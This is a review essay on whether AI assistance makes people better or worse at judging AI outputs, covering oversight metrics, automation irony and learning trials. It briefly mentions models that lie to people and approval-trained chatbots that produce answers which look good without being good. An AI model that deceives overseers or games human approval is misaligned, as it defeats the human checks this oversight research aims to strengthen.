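# Can AI assistance make people better at judging AI?

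## What it means to judge an AI well, and how to measure help

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching what AI systems produce and do, deciding whether it is acceptable, and stepping in when it is not. Developers use people's judgments to train their models, employers use them to decide when to accept a model's work, and governments rely on them to limit harm. Oversight gets harder as AI systems produce longer and more complicated outputs, often on subjects that the person checking knows less about than the system does. One response is to give that person an AI assistant. Researchers call this approach scalable oversight, or amplified oversight, terms that cover any method for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably check unaided. Researchers disagree about whether an AI assistant makes people better or worse judges, partly because they measure different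 things.

### Who judges AI, and what they judge

Raters score or compare a chatbot's answers, and developers use the results to train the next model. Software engineers review code that a model has written. Auditors examine what a model can do and whether it deceives its users. Officials decide whether a product meets a legal standard, and members of the public decide whether to believe an answer. Some of these people now judge actions as well as text, because AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps) can change files or send messages before anyone has read their output.

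Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people review many results over days or weeks, then retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Each kind is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, which arises when an organization makes someone responsible for an AI system without giving them the power to prevent harm.

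European law already depends on people being able to judge AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a human can override a high-risk system, and Article 26 requires the organization using it to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), an amending regulation has postponed one large group of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027. To comply, an organization will need a way to tell whether an overseer is competent.

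### Four quantities to keep apart

Suppose a reviewer marks each of an AI system's outputs as acceptable or not, and someone else knows the right answers. Unaided judgment is the reviewer's accuracy with no AI help available, and assisted judgment is their accuracy while help is available. A study also needs to measure the accuracy of the AI alone, because an assisted reviewer who scores below the AI is, on that measure, adding nothing. The lasting effect is the change in the reviewer's unaided judgment after they have worked with the help for a period and then lost it.

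*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes what a person produces with the tool, Y, from the person's unaided capability, K. K₀ is that capability at the start, K₁ is that capability after a period of use, and the change is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. Measuring K₁ properly requires testing the person after a delay, to see what they retain, and on new problems, to see what carries over.

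Y cannot be used as a measure of ΔK, because performance during practice and durable learning can move in opposite directions. Struggling to recall something, or catching one's own mistake, slows a person down but often makes the learning last. Cognitive offloading, or letting a tool do thinking one would otherwise do oneself, can remove that effort while improving the immediate result. Records of AI use contain millions of examples of Y but no measurement of K. The controlled trials that Fan reviews do measure K, and some show gains while others show losses. In one, software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz.

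### Reliance, calibration and complementarity

Over-reliance means following the AI where it is wrong and the person would have done better alone. Under-reliance means failing to use its help where it is right. Most researchers observe both with a procedure borrowed from older studies of human advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this procedure as the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice and decides what to do with it. In the common two-step version, the person answers, sees the AI's answer, and may then revise their own.

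The simplest measure is how often people switch to the AI's answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives a more exact one: the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's own. Cases of agreement drop out, since they show nothing about whom the person is following. But neither number shows whether the switching was wise. For that the researcher also needs the right answer, which yields the four outcomes that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists:

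| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance, a form of under-reliance |

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used a looser definition, which counts any wrong final answer that follows wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person was wrong to begin with. Two papers can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behavior. Twenty of the 22 experiments used the two-step procedure, which makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Designers have also tried this to reduce over-reliance, so a reviewer at work who sees the AI's verdict straight away may rely on it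 more than the laboratory figures suggest.

Calibration is the match between how confident a judge is and how often the judge is right. A reviewer who claims to be 80% sure of a hundred verdicts should be right about eighty of them. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) sorted answers into five levels of confidence and measured calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the levels. Their participants answered difficult exam questions with and without a chatbot. With the chatbot, accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, but average confidence rose further, from 54% to 80%, and the calibration error doubled from 6 points to 12. On a reading test with a five-minute limit, the error fell from 17 points to 7. So help can make people more accurate while making their confidence either a better or a worse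 guide to their mistakes, which matters wherever confidence decides which cases are checked again.

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together judge better than either does alone. This is a stricter standard than improving on the unaided person. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) called the stricter standard "human-AI synergy" and the weaker one "human augmentation". In an updated analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people without it by about half a standard deviation (0.53), which meets the weaker standard. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI by about a third of a standard deviation (0.35), which fails the stricter one.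 The tasks range well beyond judging, and results varied widely between experiments, so these averages predict little about any one tool.

Complementarity is possible only where the person and the AI make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often that happens on 3,957 questions about overseeing AI, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is dangerous. They collected answers from 416 online raters and took the most common answer among three raters for each question. Without help, these committees were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 78.0% of questions (65.3 + 12.7).

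Nobody has that knowledge in practice. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data and confidence signals for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's. The best selection rule for each combination scored, on average, 0.3 points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which used other material, reports that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and that combining the two gained 0.4 points over the AI alone.

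### A worked example

In this invented example, a reviewer checks an AI system's outputs, and an AI assistant offers a verdict on each one. The assistant is right 80% of the time.

| Invented figures | Share of cases | Reviewer unaided | Reviewer with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 80% | 75% | 90% |
| Assistant wrong | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| All cases | 100% | 70% | 78% |

The bottom row is a weighted average: 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70 without help, and 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 with it. The assistant alone scores 80%, so an employer would get more right verdicts by dropping the reviewer. An employer who compares only the 70 and the 78 will miss this and conclude that the assistant works.

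The reviewer has also become worse at catching the assistant's errors, and catching them is often the reason for having a reviewer. The assistant errs on 20 of every hundred cases. The reviewer gets 10 of those 20 right when working alone, but only 6 when shown the assistant's verdict, so over-reliance accounts for at least four wrong verdicts in every hundred. The reviewer also under-relies on the assistant, still getting 8 wrong of the 80 cases where the assistant is right.

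Suppose the same reviewer now has an assistant that is right half the time, and the reviewer's accuracy stays the same on the cases the assistant gets right and on those it gets wrong. Unaided accuracy is 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 50 = 62.5%, and assisted accuracy is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60%. The assistance now lowers accuracy, although the reviewer responds to it exactly as before. If p is the share of cases the assistant gets right, assistance changes accuracy by 15p − 20(1 − p) points, so it helps only when p is above 4/7, or about 57%. The assisted reviewer is more accurate than the assistant alone only when p is below 75%. Between these two thresholds, the reviewer and assistant are complementary, because together they are more accurate than either is alone. At p = 70%, for example, the reviewer alone scores 67.5%, the assistant 70%, and the pair 72%. Complementarity can therefore disappear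 when a better model replaces the old one, even if the reviewer doesn't change.

Real raters show a similar split. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. One showed raters up to three candidate answers with reasons, and the other broke the question into parts and filled in those the model was confident about. On questions that the comparison model got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the candidate answers and by 11.5 with the divided task. On questions it got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided task. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided task, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would have missed these changes.

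Accuracy was lower with help in some of the cases where it would matter most. On detailed plans that were unsafe for an agent to carry out, unaided committees were right 89.7% of the time, against 81.2% and 84.9% with help. Shi and colleagues describe these as comparisons between conditions, which do not prove that the help caused the difference. The assistants also lacked the web search that the comparison models had on some factual questions.

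The invented table doesn't measure the lasting effect. If the assistant were removed after six months, the reviewer might score 76%, having learned from its explanations, or 64%, having stopped practicing. Either score would be equally consistent with the table's 70% and 78%. Most of the published evidence has the same limit. Vaccaro and colleagues state that their estimates do not establish what happens to learning or skill retention. Bowman and colleagues could not have detected a lasting effect either, because their participants answered all the assisted questions before any unaided ones, so there was no initial unaided score to compare with.

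To measure whether AI help improves people's own judgment, researchers need to test them unaided before the help begins and again some time after it ends. They also need a comparison group that practices without AI, because people also change through practice alone. None of the studies of general-purpose assistants that Fan reviewed links records of how individuals use them to the same people's later unaided performance at any meaningful scale.

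### The hopeful argument

The case for AI help goes back to Engelbart (1962), whose Stanford Research Institute report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set out to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a person, their tools, language and methods, and their training in using them. He imagined an architect designing a building on a screen while a computer, the architect's "clerk", works out whether sunlight from a window will dazzle drivers on the road above. The architect sees problems they would otherwise have missed, and still makes the decisions.

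Engelbart also proposed pursuing the quickest gains first and using the added effectiveness to pursue later ones. A shorter version of the report, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), distinguishes what a person can do alone, what a tool can do alone, and what the two can do together. These correspond closely to unaided human judgment, the AI's judgment alone, and AI-assisted human judgment.

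The argument for using AI in oversight is that the progress which makes AI outputs hard to check also produces better assistants for checking them. If each generation of tools makes people better judges, they can use it to supervise the next. Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried a test of this idea called "sandwiching", which Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary participants but performs worse than experts. The participants must get reliable answers out of the model without expert help. Their answers are graded only afterwards, by experts or against an answer key.

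Using only a chat window to consult the model, participants did better than either they or the model did alone, which is called complementarity. They did so even though the model made frequent mistakes. On the exam questions, individuals scored 57% unaided, the model scored 66% at its best, and individuals using the model scored 75%. On the timed reading test, the scores were 49%, 67% and 77%.

The 2022 study was also small, with ten participants. The analysis left out two of them, one on each task, because they had beaten the model unaided. Participants learned the right answer after every question, which people overseeing a superhuman system could not expect. Some accepted false claims that the model made confidently, and Bowman and colleagues did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues,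 2025), proposes complementarity as an explicit goal for oversight. It reports that a fact-checking assistant improved people's accuracy, and that the effect depended on what the assistant displayed.

### The worried argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plant operators and aircraft crews. Designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They leave the operator with whatever they could not automate, especially watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Both tasks need skills that the automation prevents the operator from practicing.

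Bainbridge argued that manual skill deteriorates without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become an inexperienced one. Losing a skill one once had is called deskilling. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and they develop it only through use and feedback, so classroom instruction cannot replace practice. Failures call for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than average just when they have less. Bainbridge also saw a problem for the next generation of operators. Those of the time had learned by controlling plants by hand, but their successors would never acquire those skills.

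Bainbridge raised a separate objection to monitoring itself. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person cannot check those decisions one by one. The operator can only judge whether they look "acceptable", and it is unclear why anyone should trust that judgment if human judgment was inadequate to begin with. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task." Unlike the point about practice, this objection would hold even if the operator's skills never faded.

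Bainbridge proposed some remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practice on simulators, and computers could make decisions in a way, and at a speed, that a person can follow, even if that is less efficient. The paper's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Bainbridge also wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they did not have to think about it, and the same doubt applies to fluent AI explanations.

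Forty-two years later, some of the people who build AI described the same worry about their own work. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers about their use of its model Claude, and on interviews with 53 of them. The company's researchers called the problem the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that may fade from overusing it. One employee was more concerned about "the oversight and supervision problem" than about their personal skills. Others had noticed that they no longer learned how a whole system worked while looking for a fault, because Claude took them directly to it. A senior engineer who had learned to program "the hard way" felt safe because they knew what a right answer looks like, but thought a beginner would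 need deliberate effort to reach the same point. Some staff now do certain tasks without Claude to maintain their skills.

Colleagues disagreed. One said that working with Claude still took careful thought and had sped up learning in some areas. Another admitted to losing skills but expected that they "could come back if they ever needed to". A third rejected the idea of getting rusty, saying it only makes sense if programming will someday return to what it was before AI. Several compared the change to the arrival of high-level programming languages, which freed programmers from managing memory by hand. But one of them pointed out that most engineers lost their deep understanding of memory as a result.

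These are opinions from volunteers who work for the company that makes the product, and their answers were not anonymous. Nobody tested whether anyone's skill had changed. The survey also dates from August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. At the time, more than half of respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

The two arguments mostly concern different quantities, and both could be correct. Engelbart and Bowman's group asked what a person can do with the tool, while Bainbridge asked what remains of the person's own skill. An optimist can answer that fading skill is harmless as long as the tool is always available. That answer is weakest where the tool may make the same mistakes as the system under review, because then only something independent of both can reveal the error. Engelbart's architect had no reason to suspect the clerk that calculated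 sun angles, but a reviewer who asks one AI model about the work of another, perhaps from the same company, has more reason for doubt.

### Skill in a field and skill at judging AI

Much of the research on AI help measures skill in a particular field, such as reading medical scans, writing code or checking facts. Judging an AI takes both skill in the field and knowledge of how AI systems go wrong, and a person can have either without the other. Bowman's participants learned to trust the model's recall of facts and to doubt its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They also learned to restart the conversation and ask the model about each possible answer separately, to see whether it contradicted itself. They learned all this without learning any law or chemistry. Knowledge of the field matters too. A security engineer at Anthropic recognized one of Claude's proposals as clever but dangerous,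 and thought it took experience to see the danger.

Evidence that AI help made doctors better at reading scans is not enough to show that AI help makes people better at judging AI. One reason is that chatbots, unlike scans, are trained partly on human approval, which can reward answers that look good without being good. Another is that the experiments seldom involve the people who oversee AI. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and seven of the studies used a simulated AI instead of a real one.

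The tasks that Shi and colleagues chose are closer to real oversight, though their raters were online workers too. The results still varied with what was being judged. On tests of whether a model was deceiving someone, people were right where the AI was wrong comparatively often. On questions of bias and fairness, the AI was more often right where people were wrong.

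## Learning with AI: when a beginner keeps the skill

Bainbridge expected that the next generation of plant operators would never acquire the skills their predecessors had learned by running the plant by hand. Someone who enters a profession today with an AI assistant is in a similar position, and may later have to judge what such assistants produce. Researchers have tested this worry by giving beginners AI help and then taking it away. Afterwards, these beginners did worse than beginners who never had the help in some experiments and better in others.

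### Two ways of learning

One way to learn a skill is to try, fail and correct the mistake. A trainee reading a lung scan looks for anything unusual, decides which features matter, combines them into a diagnosis and finds out whether it was right. A wrong diagnosis shows the trainee where the rule they used fails. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue that nothing can replace this cycle. They say nobody learns to paint by examining finished paintings, or to prove theorems by reading completed proofs. A tool that makes the attempts and corrections for learners may therefore stop them from developing the skill.

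The other way to learn is by observing worked cases. A beginner who sees many scans with the diagnosis attached can work out what distinguishes the dangerous ones. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, compare this with training a machine-learning system on labeled data. They point out that learning by trying teaches beginners little at first, because they don't yet know which features deserve attention.

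AI can remove the first kind of learning, from attempts, or supply the second, from worked cases. A beginner who asks a chatbot for a finished answer skips the attempt and the mistakes that would have come with it. This is a form of cognitive offloading, and it may harm a beginner more than an expert, who has already built the skill. But when an AI system outlines a suspicious spot on a scan and estimates the probability of cancer, it also produces a worked case, and it can do this for as many scans as the beginner wants to study.

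### Lung scans with and without AI

He and colleagues ran two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China, with medical trainees who were new to reading scans. In the first, 336 trainees attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, after which they classified 30 chest CT scans as benign or malignant. For half the trainees, the workshop included the output of an AI system. For each case, the system outlined the nodule (the suspicious spot) in green, gave a probability that it was malignant, and listed seven measurements such as volume and location. The other half saw the same instructor discuss the same cases without the AI output.

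Separately, the researchers randomly chose which trainees would see the AI's output while classifying the 30 scans. The two yes-or-no assignments produced four groups of 84 trainees each (a 2×2 design). The correct answers came from tissue examined after surgery or, for benign nodules, from three years without significant change.

| Average accuracy | Classified scans without AI | Classified scans with AI |
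|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

The left column shows trainees' accuracy without AI. Those who had trained with AI were 3.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had trained without it, or about one more scan in thirty. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 6.3 points, so the true effect could be very small. Trainees who had AI in both phases did best. The AI alone was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83.3%), and no group's average beat that, so none reached complementarity.

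Trainees who had AI only while classifying missed more cancers than trainees with no AI, recognizing 70.6% of them compared with 78.8%. Their overall accuracy was still higher because they raised far fewer false alarms. Trainees who had AI in both phases recognized about 83% of the cancers, but the difference from having no AI was not statistically clear.

### Following good advice and overriding bad advice

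This experiment also directly tested how well trainees judged an AI. Two of the groups saw the AI's output on the 30 scans, but only one of them had trained with it. On the 25 scans the AI got right, the group that had trained with it disagreed with it 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the other group. On the five it got wrong, the two groups disagreed with it about equally often (65.5% and 66.7%).

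These figures account for the whole gap between 75.5% and 81.3% in the table. The group that trained with AI was right on 84.5% of the 25 scans and 65.5% of the five, or 81.3% overall. Its advantage came entirely from accepting correct advice more often.

The AI gives a probability, so whether its verdict is "malignant" depends on a cutoff, which the main analysis set at 50%. He and colleagues repeated the analysis with a cutoff of 95%. The AI's verdict was then wrong on 13 scans instead of five, and on those 13 the trainees who had trained with AI departed from it more often, 81.2% of the time against 70.5%. Their advantage when the AI was correct shrank to 2.1 points, which could be chance. He and colleagues take the two analyses together as evidence that training with AI made people better at judging when to follow it and when to override it.

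However, the stricter cutoff is a doubtful measure of whether trainees overrode the AI. Raising the cutoff can only change verdicts from "malignant" to "benign", so any errors it adds must be cancers to which the AI had given a probability between 50% and 95%. A trainee who saw a figure of 80% and diagnosed cancer was agreeing with the AI in the ordinary sense, but the stricter analysis counts that trainee as having overridden a wrong verdict. At the 50% cutoff, training with AI helped people accept good advice but made no measurable difference to whether they caught bad advice. That result rests on only five scans, too few to show how the trainees would handle an AI's mistakes in general.

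Trainees' confidence ratings provide some further evidence. He and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 50% to 100% and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy. When trainees worked alone, the gap was 13.6 points for those who never had AI and 10.2 for those who had it only in the workshop, so confidence was a slightly better guide to accuracy for those who had AI in the workshop.

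### Shared mistakes and the three-person vote

Hospitals and AI developers often combine several people's judgments, but a second opinion adds little if both people make the same mistakes. For each scan a trainee got wrong, He and colleagues counted how many others in the same group also got it wrong, then averaged these counts to give the trainee a score. The average score was 47.1 without AI, 41.3 with AI only in the workshop, 25.7 with AI only while classifying, and 21.2 with AI in both. Part of this drop is automatic, because when trainees make fewer mistakes overall, fewer of them get the same scan wrong.

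A better test is how much people gain by voting. He and colleagues formed every possible trio within a group on paper and took each trio's majority answer. If three people are each right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least two are right is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.678, this is 75.6%. The trios without AI scored only 70.5%, because their members tended to fail on the same scans.

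| AI help in the first experiment | One trainee | Vote of three | Vote if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Classifying only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, voting added 2.7 of a possible 7.8 points, or about a third of the potential gain. For trainees who had AI only in the workshop, the share was about a quarter. They had all studied the same ten annotated cases and may have learned to look for the same things. For those who had AI while classifying, the share was about three-quarters. Trios with AI in both phases scored 88.8%, compared with 83.3% for the AI alone, so the groups showed complementarity even though the average individual did not.

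Surprisingly, the trainees did not converge on the same mistakes, even though they looked at the same AI output. He and colleagues suggest that the trainees compared the AI's reading with their own and refined their understanding in different ways. A simpler possibility is that the AI was right on scans that most trainees found difficult, so its help removed the mistakes they had in common. That is less likely to be the full explanation, because in the second experiment the benefit also appeared on scans that people judged alone.

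### The second lung-scan experiment

He and colleagues then tested whether trainees could learn the task by using AI on it. They divided 240 new trainees into three groups of 80. The first group never had AI. The second trained without AI, then used it on scans 1 to 15. In the workshop, the third group used a reduced version that showed the nodule and the probability of malignancy but not the seven measurements, and they had no AI afterwards. All three groups worked unaided on scans 16 to 30.

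| AI help in the second experiment | One trainee, scans 16–30 | Vote of three, scans 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 82.1% |
| Full AI on scans 1–15 | 87.7% | 93.2% |
| Reduced AI in the workshop | 82.4% | 86.1% |

After the AI was taken away, trainees who had used it were 9.9 points more accurate than a control group that had never had it, which suggests they had not simply relied on its answers without thinking. While they had the AI, they disagreed with 75.6% of its wrong verdicts and only 13.8% of its right ones. Their confidence afterwards also matched their accuracy more closely than the control group's did.

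The third group improved by 4.7 points even though it could not see the measurements. If the trainees had merely memorized the AI's criteria, hiding the measurements should have removed the benefit. He and colleagues therefore conclude that beginners can build their own understanding from scans paired with good estimates, while Richardson and colleagues say they cannot. However, the version without measurements did not improve calibration, and voting helped this group no more than it helped the control group.

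Some features of the experiments limit how far the result extends. Scan 16 came directly after scan 15, so the experiments measured the lasting effect only within one sitting. As far as the paper describes the procedure, nobody told trainees after each scan whether they had been right, so the control group practiced without correction. The top 3% of performers won about $29, which gave everyone a reason to pay attention. The trainees were also beginners using one system in one hospital, and experienced doctors might respond differently.

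### Engineers learning a programming library

An experiment with software engineers produced the opposite result. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a package of ready-made code that other programs can use. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the 52 participants were mostly junior and had used Python at least weekly for more than a year. None knew the library, Trio, which handles tasks that run at the same time. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request.

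Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50%, and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. The 17% loss mentioned earlier is this gap of 17 percentage points, which is a quarter of the hand-coding group's score. The AI group had finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

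The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and why it fails. Shen and Tamkin weighted the quiz toward debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to check AI-written code. The result is therefore more directly relevant to oversight than most studies of learning are. The gap probably arose because engineers without AI ran into more errors, including errors involving the concepts in the quiz, and had to resolve them on their own.

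Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant.

| How engineers used the AI | Engineers | Average quiz score | Minutes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked follow-up questions | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
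| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The engineers who had the AI write everything and those who asked follow-up questions worked in almost the same way except for the questions, but their scores differed by 47 points. However, one group had only four people and the other had two. The engineers also chose their own approach, and someone inclined to ask good questions might have scored well regardless. The table is useful for forming hypotheses about how to use AI, but it is not evidence that switching approaches would raise anyone's score. The quiz also came within minutes of the task.

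### A plain chatbot and a hint-giving tutor

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, used random assignment to compare two AI designs, which Shen and Tamkin did not do. About a thousand high-school students in Turkey practiced mathematics in class. One group had only their notes and textbook, a second also had a plain chat window to GPT-4, and a third had a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints designed by teachers.

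Fan reports that the plain chatbot raised scores by 48% during practice. On a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. (This 17% is relative to the comparison group's grade, unlike the 17 points in the coding study.) Bastani and colleagues say these students used the chatbot as a "crutch".

The hint-giving version largely avoided the loss. Students who used it solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, but did no better on the test.

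In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI assistance also makes people stop trying. They recruited American adults online to solve fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. They then removed the assistant without warning for three final problems. Everyone could skip problems without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

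On the final problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. This comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded anyone who failed most of the early problems, and people with poor arithmetic could pass that filter by asking the AI. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, they filtered by an unaided pretest instead. The difference in solving shrank to 6 points (71% for the AI group, 77% for the control group), and the difference in skipping (10% and 7%) was no longer statistically clear. In a third experiment, which used reading comprehension questions, both differences were clear. The AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

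In the second experiment, participants also reported how they had used the AI. Those who mainly asked for answers, 61% of the group, later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and the few who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. All had done about equally well on the pretest. But participants chose how to use the AI, and Liu and colleagues say these differences are not necessarily causal.

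Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for giving up. Quick answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. People who never struggle may also fail to learn what they are capable of. A plainer explanation for at least part of the lower scores is that the control group had just worked through a dozen problems by hand, and most of the AI group had not. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so it is unknown whether any of these effects would have lasted until the next day.

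### Trials in which AI help taught something

Some of the best results come from AI that researchers built to teach. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which Harvard undergraduates took one physics lesson in a well-run active classroom and another with an AI tutor made for the course. On a test straight afterwards, students had learned roughly twice as much from the AI lesson. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on 165 pupils in UK secondary schools. Human tutors reviewed every message that the AI tutor drafted, and pupils in these sessions did at least as well as those with a human tutor alone. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors.

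*StudentBench* excluded sessions with low effort, very fast responses or frequent switching between browser tabs, so its results describe students who took the tutoring seriously. A much larger trial suggests that many students don't. Over two school years, Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned grades within 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and withholds answers. The students were below grade level and used the program in sessions they already had to attend.

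Mathematics scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread out) over a school year, compared with an average of about 0.3 for human tutoring programs. One would expect about the same gain from the same practice without an AI tutor. Although 96% of pupils sent Khanmigo at least one message, the typical pupil sent none on two-thirds of practice days and consulted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. None of this changed detectably when Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that a keen student could use the tool as a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way.

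General-purpose chatbots can help too. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They allowed AI in some rooms and forbade it in others. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students in the AI rooms scored 6.7 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. They had spent less of their time drafting and more reading and searching. They also broke the test rules more often, which the researchers estimate could account for up to a third of the immediate gain.

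The results for the essays depended on how students used the AI. Students who mostly had ChatGPT do the work produced much better essays while they had it, by 0.54 standard deviations, but this advantage had vanished a week later. Those who mostly asked for explanations wrote essays that were hardly better at first and somewhat better a week later, though the latter estimate was imprecise. Students had again chosen for themselves how to use the AI. The overall gain was also uneven, and the weakest quarter of students, by admission test or by grades, gained almost nothing.

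In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 2,238 adults five principles of clear writing. Some then practiced by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles instantly, some practiced alone, and some didn't practice. The AI group typed about a quarter as many keystrokes as those who practiced alone, but scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than them on a new letter without AI. The advantage was just as large a day later, when those who had practiced alone did no better than those who hadn't practiced.

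In a later experiment, people who only looked at one letter the AI had rewritten improved as much as those who practiced with the tool, so the benefit seems to have come from the example. In another experiment, practicing with AI beat feedback from professional editors by a smaller margin, 0.20 standard deviations, but raters who were asked whom they would interview had no preference between the two groups' letters. The main scores came from a language model that graded how well each letter followed the five principles, so they measure how well people absorbed the style the tool demonstrated. Human graders' scores agreed fairly well with the model's on a sample of 100 letters.

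### What could explain the split

Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 other estimates from 13 randomized experiments. On average, AI improved learning by 0.18 standard deviations, but the results varied widely. The negative effects often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and the positive effects from designs where it acted as a coach. This description fits the trials, but it doesn't explain what makes an AI a coach.

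A beginner may be more likely to keep the skill if the AI gives only hints instead of full answers. The best evidence is the Turkish trial, because Bastani and colleagues assigned the two designs at random. The fraction solvers who asked for hints fit the same pattern. But the lung-scan trainees learned from seeing the AI's complete estimate, and the letter writers learned from seeing a finished letter. Hints also have a poor record of producing gains. In the Turkish trial, withholding answers prevented harm, but the students with the hint-giving tutor only did as well as those without AI. The Tennessee pupils mostly ignored the hints.

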